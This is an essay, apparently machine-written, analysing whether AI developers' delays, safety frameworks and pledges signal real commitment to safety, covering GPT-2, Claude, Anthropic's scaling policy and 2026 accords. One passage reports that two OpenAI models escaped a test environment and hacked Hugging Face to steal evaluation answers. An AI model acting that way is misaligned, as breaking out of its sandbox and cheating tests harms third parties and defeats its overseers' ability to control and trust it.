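OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019 was easy for outsiders to follow, but it cost the lab almost nothing in sales. Anthropic may have lost a lot of business by holding back its first Claude model in 2022, but it kept the delay quiet at the time. Dario Amodei was involved in both decisions. He helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, and he was running Anthropic when it decided to delay Claude.

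### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 was a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text on many subjects. OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab, had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that only a few would at first, giving the field time to discuss what to publish.

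In May OpenAI adopted a plan it called *staged release*. It would publish increasingly large versions of GPT-2, measured by their number of *parameters* (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and study the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
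| February | 124 million | The full model could help people deceive and abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's partners used the delay for research. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found news articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By November, the Cornell team had also scored each version's credibility out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version half its size scored 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could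 adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector identified only about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

A delay can distinguish a developer committed to safety only if the developer does something useful with the time, and OpenAI seems to have done so. But some of this work might have gone faster if the model had been public. Vanya Cohen, who built a copy of GPT-2 at Brown University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models are the best tools for detecting the text they generate.

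### How quickly others caught up

Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own version of the full model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. According to CSET, he meant to defy OpenAI's strategy but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. Two other groups, the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also held back their largest models. OpenAI's example therefore had some influence on others, although OpenAI had no power over them.

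That influence did not last until November. In late August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a model the same size as the full GPT-2 that performed about as well on most of their tests. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done most of what OpenAI hoped would be difficult, using about $50,000 worth of computing power. Other organisations released even larger models that autumn. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The delay could have prevented very little misuse in its last ten weeks or so, because anyone could already download a similar model.

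A staged release also fails if somebody leaks the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company let people use the model on its own servers before publishing the *weights*, the file of parameters needed to run a model independently. The weights leaked after 12 days.

### What OpenAI gave up

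OpenAI had no product on sale in 2019 and would have given GPT-2 away, so it lost no sales by waiting. This makes the delay poor evidence of commitment, however long it lasted. By the rule given earlier, a convincing delay must last at least *R*/*k* weeks, where *R* is the reward for being trusted and *k* is a commercial developer's weekly loss. If trust had been worth only $1m to such a developer and each week of delay had cost it $10,000, OpenAI would have had to wait 100 weeks, but it waited 38.

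OpenAI did lose some goodwill by delaying GPT-2's full release. CSET noted that many machine-learning researchers thought the decision damaged academic openness and made OpenAI's results harder to verify. They also accused OpenAI of creating hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt and fear-mongering. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even though they didn't consider GPT-2 especially dangerous.

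Some evidence supports the charge that OpenAI sought publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, so it evidently wanted coverage, and a story about dangerous AI would attract more of it. The coverage was also more alarming than OpenAI's own position. The headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reflects what much of the public took from the February announcement. OpenAI's representatives said they worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2, but The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI for the confusion because it had put both subjects in the same email to reporters.

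Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever build AI as capable as people, they will need past examples of how to handle risky research, and somebody has to create those examples. Setting an example requires publicity, because a lab can't start a public debate about publication by quietly withholding a model. A lab would therefore have contacted reporters whether it wanted better norms or attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

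A commercial developer might also have withheld GPT-2 to sell access to it later. This motive was plausible for OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI then released the full model for free, which counts against this explanation, but perhaps only weakly, because free alternatives had already made GPT-2 hard to sell.

### The Claude that stayed inside Anthropic

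Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the company had delayed the first version of Claude, its chatbot and first product, by roughly six months. He said Anthropic was unsure how safe the new technology was and whether it wanted to start a race.

Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. If Amodei's estimate is right, it could have done so around September 2022, more than two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Only the delay before ChatGPT's launch could have prevented a race. After that, the remaining reasons to wait were concern about safety and the ordinary work a small company needs to do before it can sell its first product. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic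 felt free to release its model after someone else had started the race. He claimed only a modest benefit from the delay, saying that the world had probably gained a few months.

GPT-2's delay was public from the first day, and outsiders could confirm that the model was ready because researchers were already using it. Outsiders could not see Claude or the decision to delay it, so the delay could not influence what regulators, customers or the public thought of Anthropic until somebody told them about it. The delay had become public by October 2023 at the latest, when a research paper on signalling used it as an example.

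### "Decoding Intentions" and OpenAI's board

The paper, CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI and compared two ways developers had tried to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a system card when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic had held back Claude.

CSET found that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks thought well of its system card, but that the card did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier without publishing comparable safety tests, presumably because customers were already using the model behind it. Competitors then hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. CSET contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. As Orland (2023) reported,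 CSET said Anthropic had deliberately chosen not to turn its technology into a product, to avoid stoking excitement about AI. CSET argued that by waiting until another company had launched something similar, Anthropic showed it was willing to forgo revenue to avoid a rush in which companies cut corners.

The comparison is useful because a system card mainly helps outsiders judge a model, while a costly delay may help them judge the company. But CSET also concluded that Anthropic's motive was to promote industry norms, not to win a larger market share later. A delay seems unlikely to promote a norm while competitors don't know about it. The lost revenue doesn't reveal the motive either, since Anthropic would have lost the same amount if it had needed longer to finish the product.

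Helen Toner, a director at CSET who also sat on OpenAI's board, co-wrote the paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected in an email that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, according to Futurism, which relayed a New York Times report. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* cited the Times's finding that he tried to remove Toner in the weeks before the board dismissed him in November 2023. A source told The New Yorker that he had played board members against each other to try to remove her, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman returned after four and a half days, and Toner left the board.

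Altman's complaint was understandable. Most companies expect directors to raise criticism in the boardroom, and readers take a director's public criticism more seriously because they assume she knows the company well. Her praise for a competitor is also more believable because she has no obvious reason to flatter it. The dispute shows that a reputation for safety was already valuable enough to fight over, at least while a regulator was asking questions.

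It does not show that the board fired Altman because he was moving too fast. When Toner resigned, she denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023). A later review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board commissioned, also rejected the idea that AI safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had arguably had a chance to seize "the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had real commercial consequences. According to Tech Newsday, he said in 2026 that the decision to wait was "very commercially expensive" and had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

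Anthropic's character should be judged by what it expected to lose by delaying Claude in 2022. Hardly anyone then foresaw how popular chatbots would become, and even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 5% chance that launching first would be worth $10bn and a 95% chance that it would be worth nothing. Its expected loss from waiting would then have been $500m. Someone who looked back after chatbots had taken off would put the sacrifice at $10bn, 20 times the expected loss. Anthropic's real expectation could have been far lower than $500m, and no outsider knows what it was.

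The benefit of the delay is uncertain too. Some people who follow the industry closely believe that OpenAI employees had heard about or seen Claude before ChatGPT came out. One critic of Anthropic gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had been impressed by a demonstration. If so, Anthropic slowed the public race less than Amodei suggests, and may even have helped to start it. This would resemble Ding's model, in which a lab speeds up when it learns how advanced its rival is.

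Anthropic's defenders reply that hearing about a competitor's unreleased model is very different from watching millions of people use one. OpenAI chose to launch ChatGPT, but Anthropic could have launched first and gained the attention and investment that followed. This seems a fair reason to give Anthropic some credit for restraint, even if rivals knew about Claude. But it assumes Claude was good enough in September 2022 to cause the same excitement, and outsiders did not see that version at the time.

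### Whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind

Some people saw the delay as part of a general policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen came away from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 with the impression that Anthropic would build models at or near the frontier for safety research, but would sell only its second-best ones and let others move first.

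This impression is understandable, since Anthropic was holding back Claude that same month. Its next releases also fit the pattern. Claude 2, released in 2023, was weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024, however, Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and promoted it as a frontier model, and it did the same with later models. People who thought Anthropic had made them a promise felt misled.

Anthropic had made no such commitment in public. One employee insisted that staff had always described the idea as general thinking about strategy, and that he had clearly understood it was not a commitment. Another employee reportedly remembered it differently, saying the idea was widespread in 2022. But someone who had been closely involved in the community debating the matter since before Anthropic existed had hardly heard of the idea before Claude 3 came out. Anthropic's defenders added that anyone who based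 firm expectations on a private conversation and a passing remark in a blog post had themselves to blame.

Without a record of what Amodei said, outsiders can't tell whether his listeners misunderstood him, he was careless, he changed his mind, or he let people believe something convenient. But the episode does show that a public promise constrains a company at least a little more than a private assurance, because anyone can quote the published text when the company breaks it. A company that leaves an investor with an impression may get the investment without running that risk. The investor should have asked for the policy in writing, since a company that meant it would have lost little by agreeing.

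The delay alone could not show what Anthropic would do next. A company that never wanted to lead would have held Claude back in 2022, but so would a company that only wanted to avoid starting the race. The two policies would have led to different decisions only after ChatGPT was released. Amodei has since favoured the second explanation, calling the gap between what Anthropic had built and what it had released a "one-time overhang", as Tech Newsday reported. However, he said this two years after Claude 3, when the first explanation would have been embarrassing.

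### Telling the story afterwards

In principle, a secret delay can be better evidence of commitment to safety than a public one. A commercial developer delays to impress people, so it has no reason to give up sales for a delay nobody will know about. If outsiders could be certain that Anthropic held back a finished, valuable product for safety and never expected credit for it, they could conclude that it was committed without having to calculate how many weeks a commercial developer would have waited.

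They can't be certain of any of this, because what they know about the decision came from the company that made it. Amodei told the story to the Council on Foreign Relations after the interviewer said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing and asked for examples to the contrary. That was a natural way to answer, and it doesn't make the story false. But a commercial developer would have had good reason to give the same answer, and could have described an ordinary product delay as caution. A developer that expects to tell the story one day can also look forward to the credit, so it isn't acting unobserved.

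A company can also choose which delays to talk about. Suppose committed developers delay 30% of their models for a long time, commercial ones delay 10%, and outsiders can't tell why. If outsiders pick one model at random and find that the developer delayed it, the probability that the developer is committed rises from 50% to 75%. But if each developer has made ten models and mentions a delay whenever it has had one, a committed developer will have a delay to mention 97% of the time and a commercial one 65% of the time, so hearing about a delay raises the probability only to 60%. Claude was Anthropic's first product, so the company had few delays to choose from in 2023, but it has many more now.

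Anthropic could have made its account easier to believe without announcing anything in 2022. That September, it could have given an independent evaluator access to Claude and a dated note explaining why it was waiting and what it expected the delay to cost, with permission to publish the note and any findings later. Outsiders would then have known that the model was ready, and Anthropic could not have revised its stated reasons after ChatGPT's success.

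## Written promises to pause, and pledges every company signs

Outsiders learned about the first Claude's delay only after it was over. In September 2023 Anthropic instead promised in advance, and in writing, to delay future models if they became too dangerous for its safeguards. The promise was part of a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, delays or pauses. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

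The core of such a framework is an *if-then commitment*. In an example from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, if an AI model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not get this help and terrorists could not steal the model's weights. Until it could do both, it would not deploy the model and would probably stop developing it. Karnofsky saw it as an advantage that people can agree on such a promise even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who doubts the danger will ever arrive expects the promise to require little more than testing, but this also makes it easy for a commercial developer to sign.

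### What it costs to break a promise

Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model with a certain dangerous capability until its safeguards are ready, which would take ten weeks. At the weekly losses used earlier, the delay would cost a commercial developer $1bn and a committed developer a net $400m. Each will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than the delay, for example because customers leave, staff resign or a regulator reacts.

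| Expected cost of breaking the promise | Committed developer | Commercial developer |
|---|---|---|
| $300m | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| $600m | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| $1.2bn | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The developers' conduct shows outsiders which one is committed only when breaking the promise would cost $600m. At $1.2bn, both developers delay, so outsiders can't tell them apart. If a breach would cost $600m but has only a 50% chance of being discovered, even the committed developer does better by breaking its promise.

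Signing a promise costs much less than keeping it. If the commercial developer sees a 20% chance that one of its models will ever have the capability, and breaking the promise would cost $600m, signing costs it $120m on average, so it will sign for any reward above $120m.

A developer can also rewrite its promise before it has to keep it. If rewriting costs $200m in lost trust, the commercial developer will do so once it thinks the chance of having to delay is above one in three, and the committed developer once it thinks the chance is above one in two. But if rivals would sell equally dangerous models anyway, the delay would cost the committed developer $1bn too, and it would rewrite its promise as early as the commercial one.

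### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

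Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". According to Williams and Freund, the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would then urge the US government to regulate.

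From then on, the promise depended on what competitors did. A casual reader could easily have missed this, because the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind left itself more room from the start. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the company wrote in 2024 that if a model reached a danger threshold too early, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It would also decide case by case which safeguards each danger required. A promise to pause or do something else is hard to break, so it does little to constrain a developer. OpenAI was stricter at the time, and said it would deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once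 safeguards were in place.

### Whether the companies kept their word

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the first year and reported a few shortfalls, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Admitting such small lapses does a company little harm, so it is weak evidence that the company would admit a large one.

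A more important promise was to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company dropped this commitment in March 2025 because it had found that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. In May it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, without publishing the detailed ASL-4 tests it had promised in 2023. This did not break the policy then in force, which Anthropic had changed less than two months earlier. That month it also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

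Anthropic kept its promise to build the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. This was the most demanding promise it had had to keep up to then. But Anthropic (2026) said it had done this at reasonable cost to the company, so keeping the promise did not show how much profit it would give up.

OpenAI may have faced a harder test in July 2026, when two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which it had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it did pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for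 someone to slow the AI race*. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Version 3

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the steps it would take regardless of what its competitors did from the stronger ones it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stronger steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

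The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, it will delay until it has matched them.

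Anthropic does not promise to delay a release if a careless competitor is close behind. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which commercial pressure to release would be strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause at other times. In the July version it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but outsiders could not tell if it failed to consider a pause.

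The company's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
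- Governments had acted slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. One security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" according to the research organisation RAND.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Williams and Freund note that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

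The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless. One critic recalled employees telling him to hold Anthropic to the policy because it was an explicit commitment, unlike the company's vaguer assurances. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that people should judge the changes on their merits, because companies that fear criticism will be reluctant to fix policies that don't work.

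Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They had already doubted that it would pause. They still accepted that something was lost, because deploying a model in breach of the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a report admitting that the risk is too high will not provoke the same reaction.

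Anthropic's main reason is serious, but it was not new. The company already had competitors in 2023, when it wrote that their conduct would be no excuse, specifically to avoid a race to the bottom, so withdrawing the promise was a reversal. A committed developer would also withdraw a promise to delay if it thought that rivals would make the delay useless, so the reversal doesn't show that Anthropic is a commercial one. The clearer lesson is that Anthropic could withdraw the promise and accept the consequences. By September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters, which suggests that its customers and investors had not punished it much.

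### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

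thezvi praised the organisers for finding wording that said as much as possible while still attracting so many important names. But the more people can comfortably sign a statement, the less each signature reveals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, accused the letter of soft-pedalling. He pointed out that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack other companies or machines that replace humanity.

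By one rough count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Signing was easiest for Anthropic's staff because their chief executive had signed, so their higher share may not mean that they care most about safety. An employee who resigns gives up more than one who signs. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That is good evidence of Coxon's beliefs, but not of what either company would sacrifice for safety.

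### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

In mid-September Amodei himself called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
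2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever others did. The other two steps bound nobody because they required agreements that did not exist. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

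Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably within days. Neither gave anything up by doing so. Karpf believed Amodei was sincere, but observed that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and argued that all his proposals would benefit the company.

Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent, because if Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on those funders, and if they earned less, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Much the same conflict of interest made the factory audits in Gujarat unreliable. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to accept those supervisors. Even so, the commitment is easier to check than most, because outsiders can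 ask the evaluators whether they got the access.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) called it "morally binding", although the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism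 and police yourselves." A company could meet the reported terms without ever delaying a model.

### What a unanimous pledge reveals

A company that refused to sign at the White House would have annoyed the government that regulates it, so a commercial developer had good reason to sign whatever it thought of the risks. When nearly every company signs, outsiders learn much more from a refusal than from a signature. Suppose 95% of committed developers and 90% of commercial ones would sign such a pledge. If outsiders start out 50% confident that a developer is committed, its signature raises their confidence only to 51%, but a refusal lowers it to 33%.

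In July, SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only leading developer conspicuously missing from the staff letter, as thezvi noticed. This absence was close to a refusal, but Musk then welcomed Amodei's essay and xAI signed the accord, so by October even this difference between developers had gone.

A company's response to binding rules may reveal more than its pledges. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but if it supports audits only while they are voluntary, it keeps the freedom to stop them.

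### Whether shared statements help rivals coordinate

A pledge that reveals nothing about anyone's type could still help companies slow down together. In the first pacing game described earlier, Alder should slow down only if it is at least 75% sure that Birch will. If a joint statement raised Alder's confidence from 60% to 80%, Alder would slow down, and Birch could reason the same way. Birch has no motive to mislead Alder in that game, because if it intends to race, it gets 3 whether or not Alder slows down.

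Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which seems closer to the truth, since a company that stays at full speed while its rivals slow down can take their customers. A lab that secretly intends to race would therefore gladly sign a call for everyone to slow down.

If so, statements are not enough, and the letter's signatories were right to ask for tools. Nolan reported that, according to experts, the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, with some way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles without government support. That support was uncertain. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not.

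### Why sanctions matter

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can sign a safety pledge and then cheat. Two teams race to build a powerful AI system and win a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions saves money and advances 1.5 times as fast as a safe team, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

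With the prize and costs that Han and colleagues chose, and a 60% risk of disaster, the average payoffs per round make this another prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other team is safe | Other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team gets | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team gets | 61 | 31 |

Before the race, each team can offer to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both teams agree. Some teams sign and keep their word, others sign and cheat, and others openly refuse. Teams tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most, and Han and colleagues calculated how common each strategy becomes over time.

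The result depends on what happens to cheats. In one version, a team can punish a partner that breaks the pledge, cutting the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest team by only 0.3, to 0.7, it still beats the cheat. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that cheats could persist when punishment was this inefficient. An outside institution can solve the problem by imposing the penalty itself, so that the honest team loses no speed.

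They also found an advantage in letting teams refuse to sign. Penalties for all unsafe conduct discouraged risk-taking even when the risk was low enough for both teams to benefit. Under a voluntary pledge, only teams that broke it faced a penalty, and honest teams could see who had refused to sign and stop making sacrifices for them. But the model leaves out harm to anyone other than the two teams, so it probably makes risk-taking look better than it is. It also assumes that a team always finds out when its partner has cheated.

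The White House Accord lacked most of what makes the pledge work in this model. No leading company refused to sign, so signing didn't show which ones were careful. Audits might expose a company that broke its word, but nothing in the accord's reported terms would slow that company down. If a rival punished it by abandoning the accord too, the audits would end for both.

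## Claude Mythos, withheld from general release until June 2026

Anthropic had no paying customers when it held back its first Claude model in 2022. By spring 2026 it was taking in hundreds of millions of dollars a week, and it again withheld its most capable model from the public, this time openly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models |
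| 7 April | It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which about 50 organisations could use |
| Late April | The White House opposed its plan to add about 70 companies |
| 2 June | It began adding about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | It put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, on general sale |
| 12 June | A US government order forced it to switch Fable 5 off |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned |

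Dario Amodei first made the February date public in October, in a reply to a critic. Amodei said the company had waited until June for stronger safeguards against hacking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*.

### What Anthropic withheld and what it kept selling

The selected organisations got the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic offered up to $100m of free use and gave $4m to open-source security groups.

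Everyone else could still buy Anthropic's Opus models. By early June the best of these was Opus 4.8. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that it cost half as much as Fable 5. Anthropic therefore gave up only the extra money customers would have spent if Mythos had also been on sale. It could still use such models itself. Its protein designers, for instance, worked with Mythos 5, the updated version that it gave to Glasswing partners on 9 June.

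Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two new products as the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to Opus 4.8. The public got most of the model in June, but access to the skills that had worried Anthropic remained restricted.

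The order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either product. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company did not choose the 19-day suspension, so outsiders can infer nothing about its priorities from it.

### What the delay may have cost

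Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying release. The dates roughly support him. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models, when they came out in June, so Anthropic held first place after the wait. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If the lead lasted from February to October, Anthropic spent half of it without selling a Mythos-class model to the public. But the GLM-5.3 comparison covers one skill, and other rivals may have caught up sooner in coding, which brought Anthropic many customers.

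Estimating the delay's financial cost takes more guesswork. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73bn in the first quarter to more than $11.5bn in the second. If revenue was spread evenly within each quarter, the company took in about $8bn in the nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5, and about $11bn in the 16 weeks from mid-February. The delay probably lasted between nine and 16 weeks, since no company can launch a model on the day it finishes training. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44%.

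Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much more it would have sold with a Mythos-class model on the market, so the table tries four guesses.

| Extra sales with the model available | Length of delay | Actual sales in that time | Gross profit lost | Loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because computing power was already full | 9 to 16 weeks | $8bn to $11bn | About $0 | About $0 |
| 5% | 9 weeks | $8bn | $180m | $20m |
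| 10% | 16 weeks | $11bn | $480m | $30m |
| 30% | 16 weeks | $11bn | $1.5bn | $90m |

The cost could therefore have been anything from almost nothing to about $1.5bn. The middle rows seem the most plausible, because sales more than doubled from one quarter to the next without the model and Anthropic was struggling to serve the customers it had. The table leaves out the free use and any customers who went to a rival for good. It also uses sales that Anthropic could not have been sure of in advance. If Anthropic had expected its end-of-February sales rate of $19bn a year to continue, the 10% guess would have implied a loss of about $260m instead of $480m.

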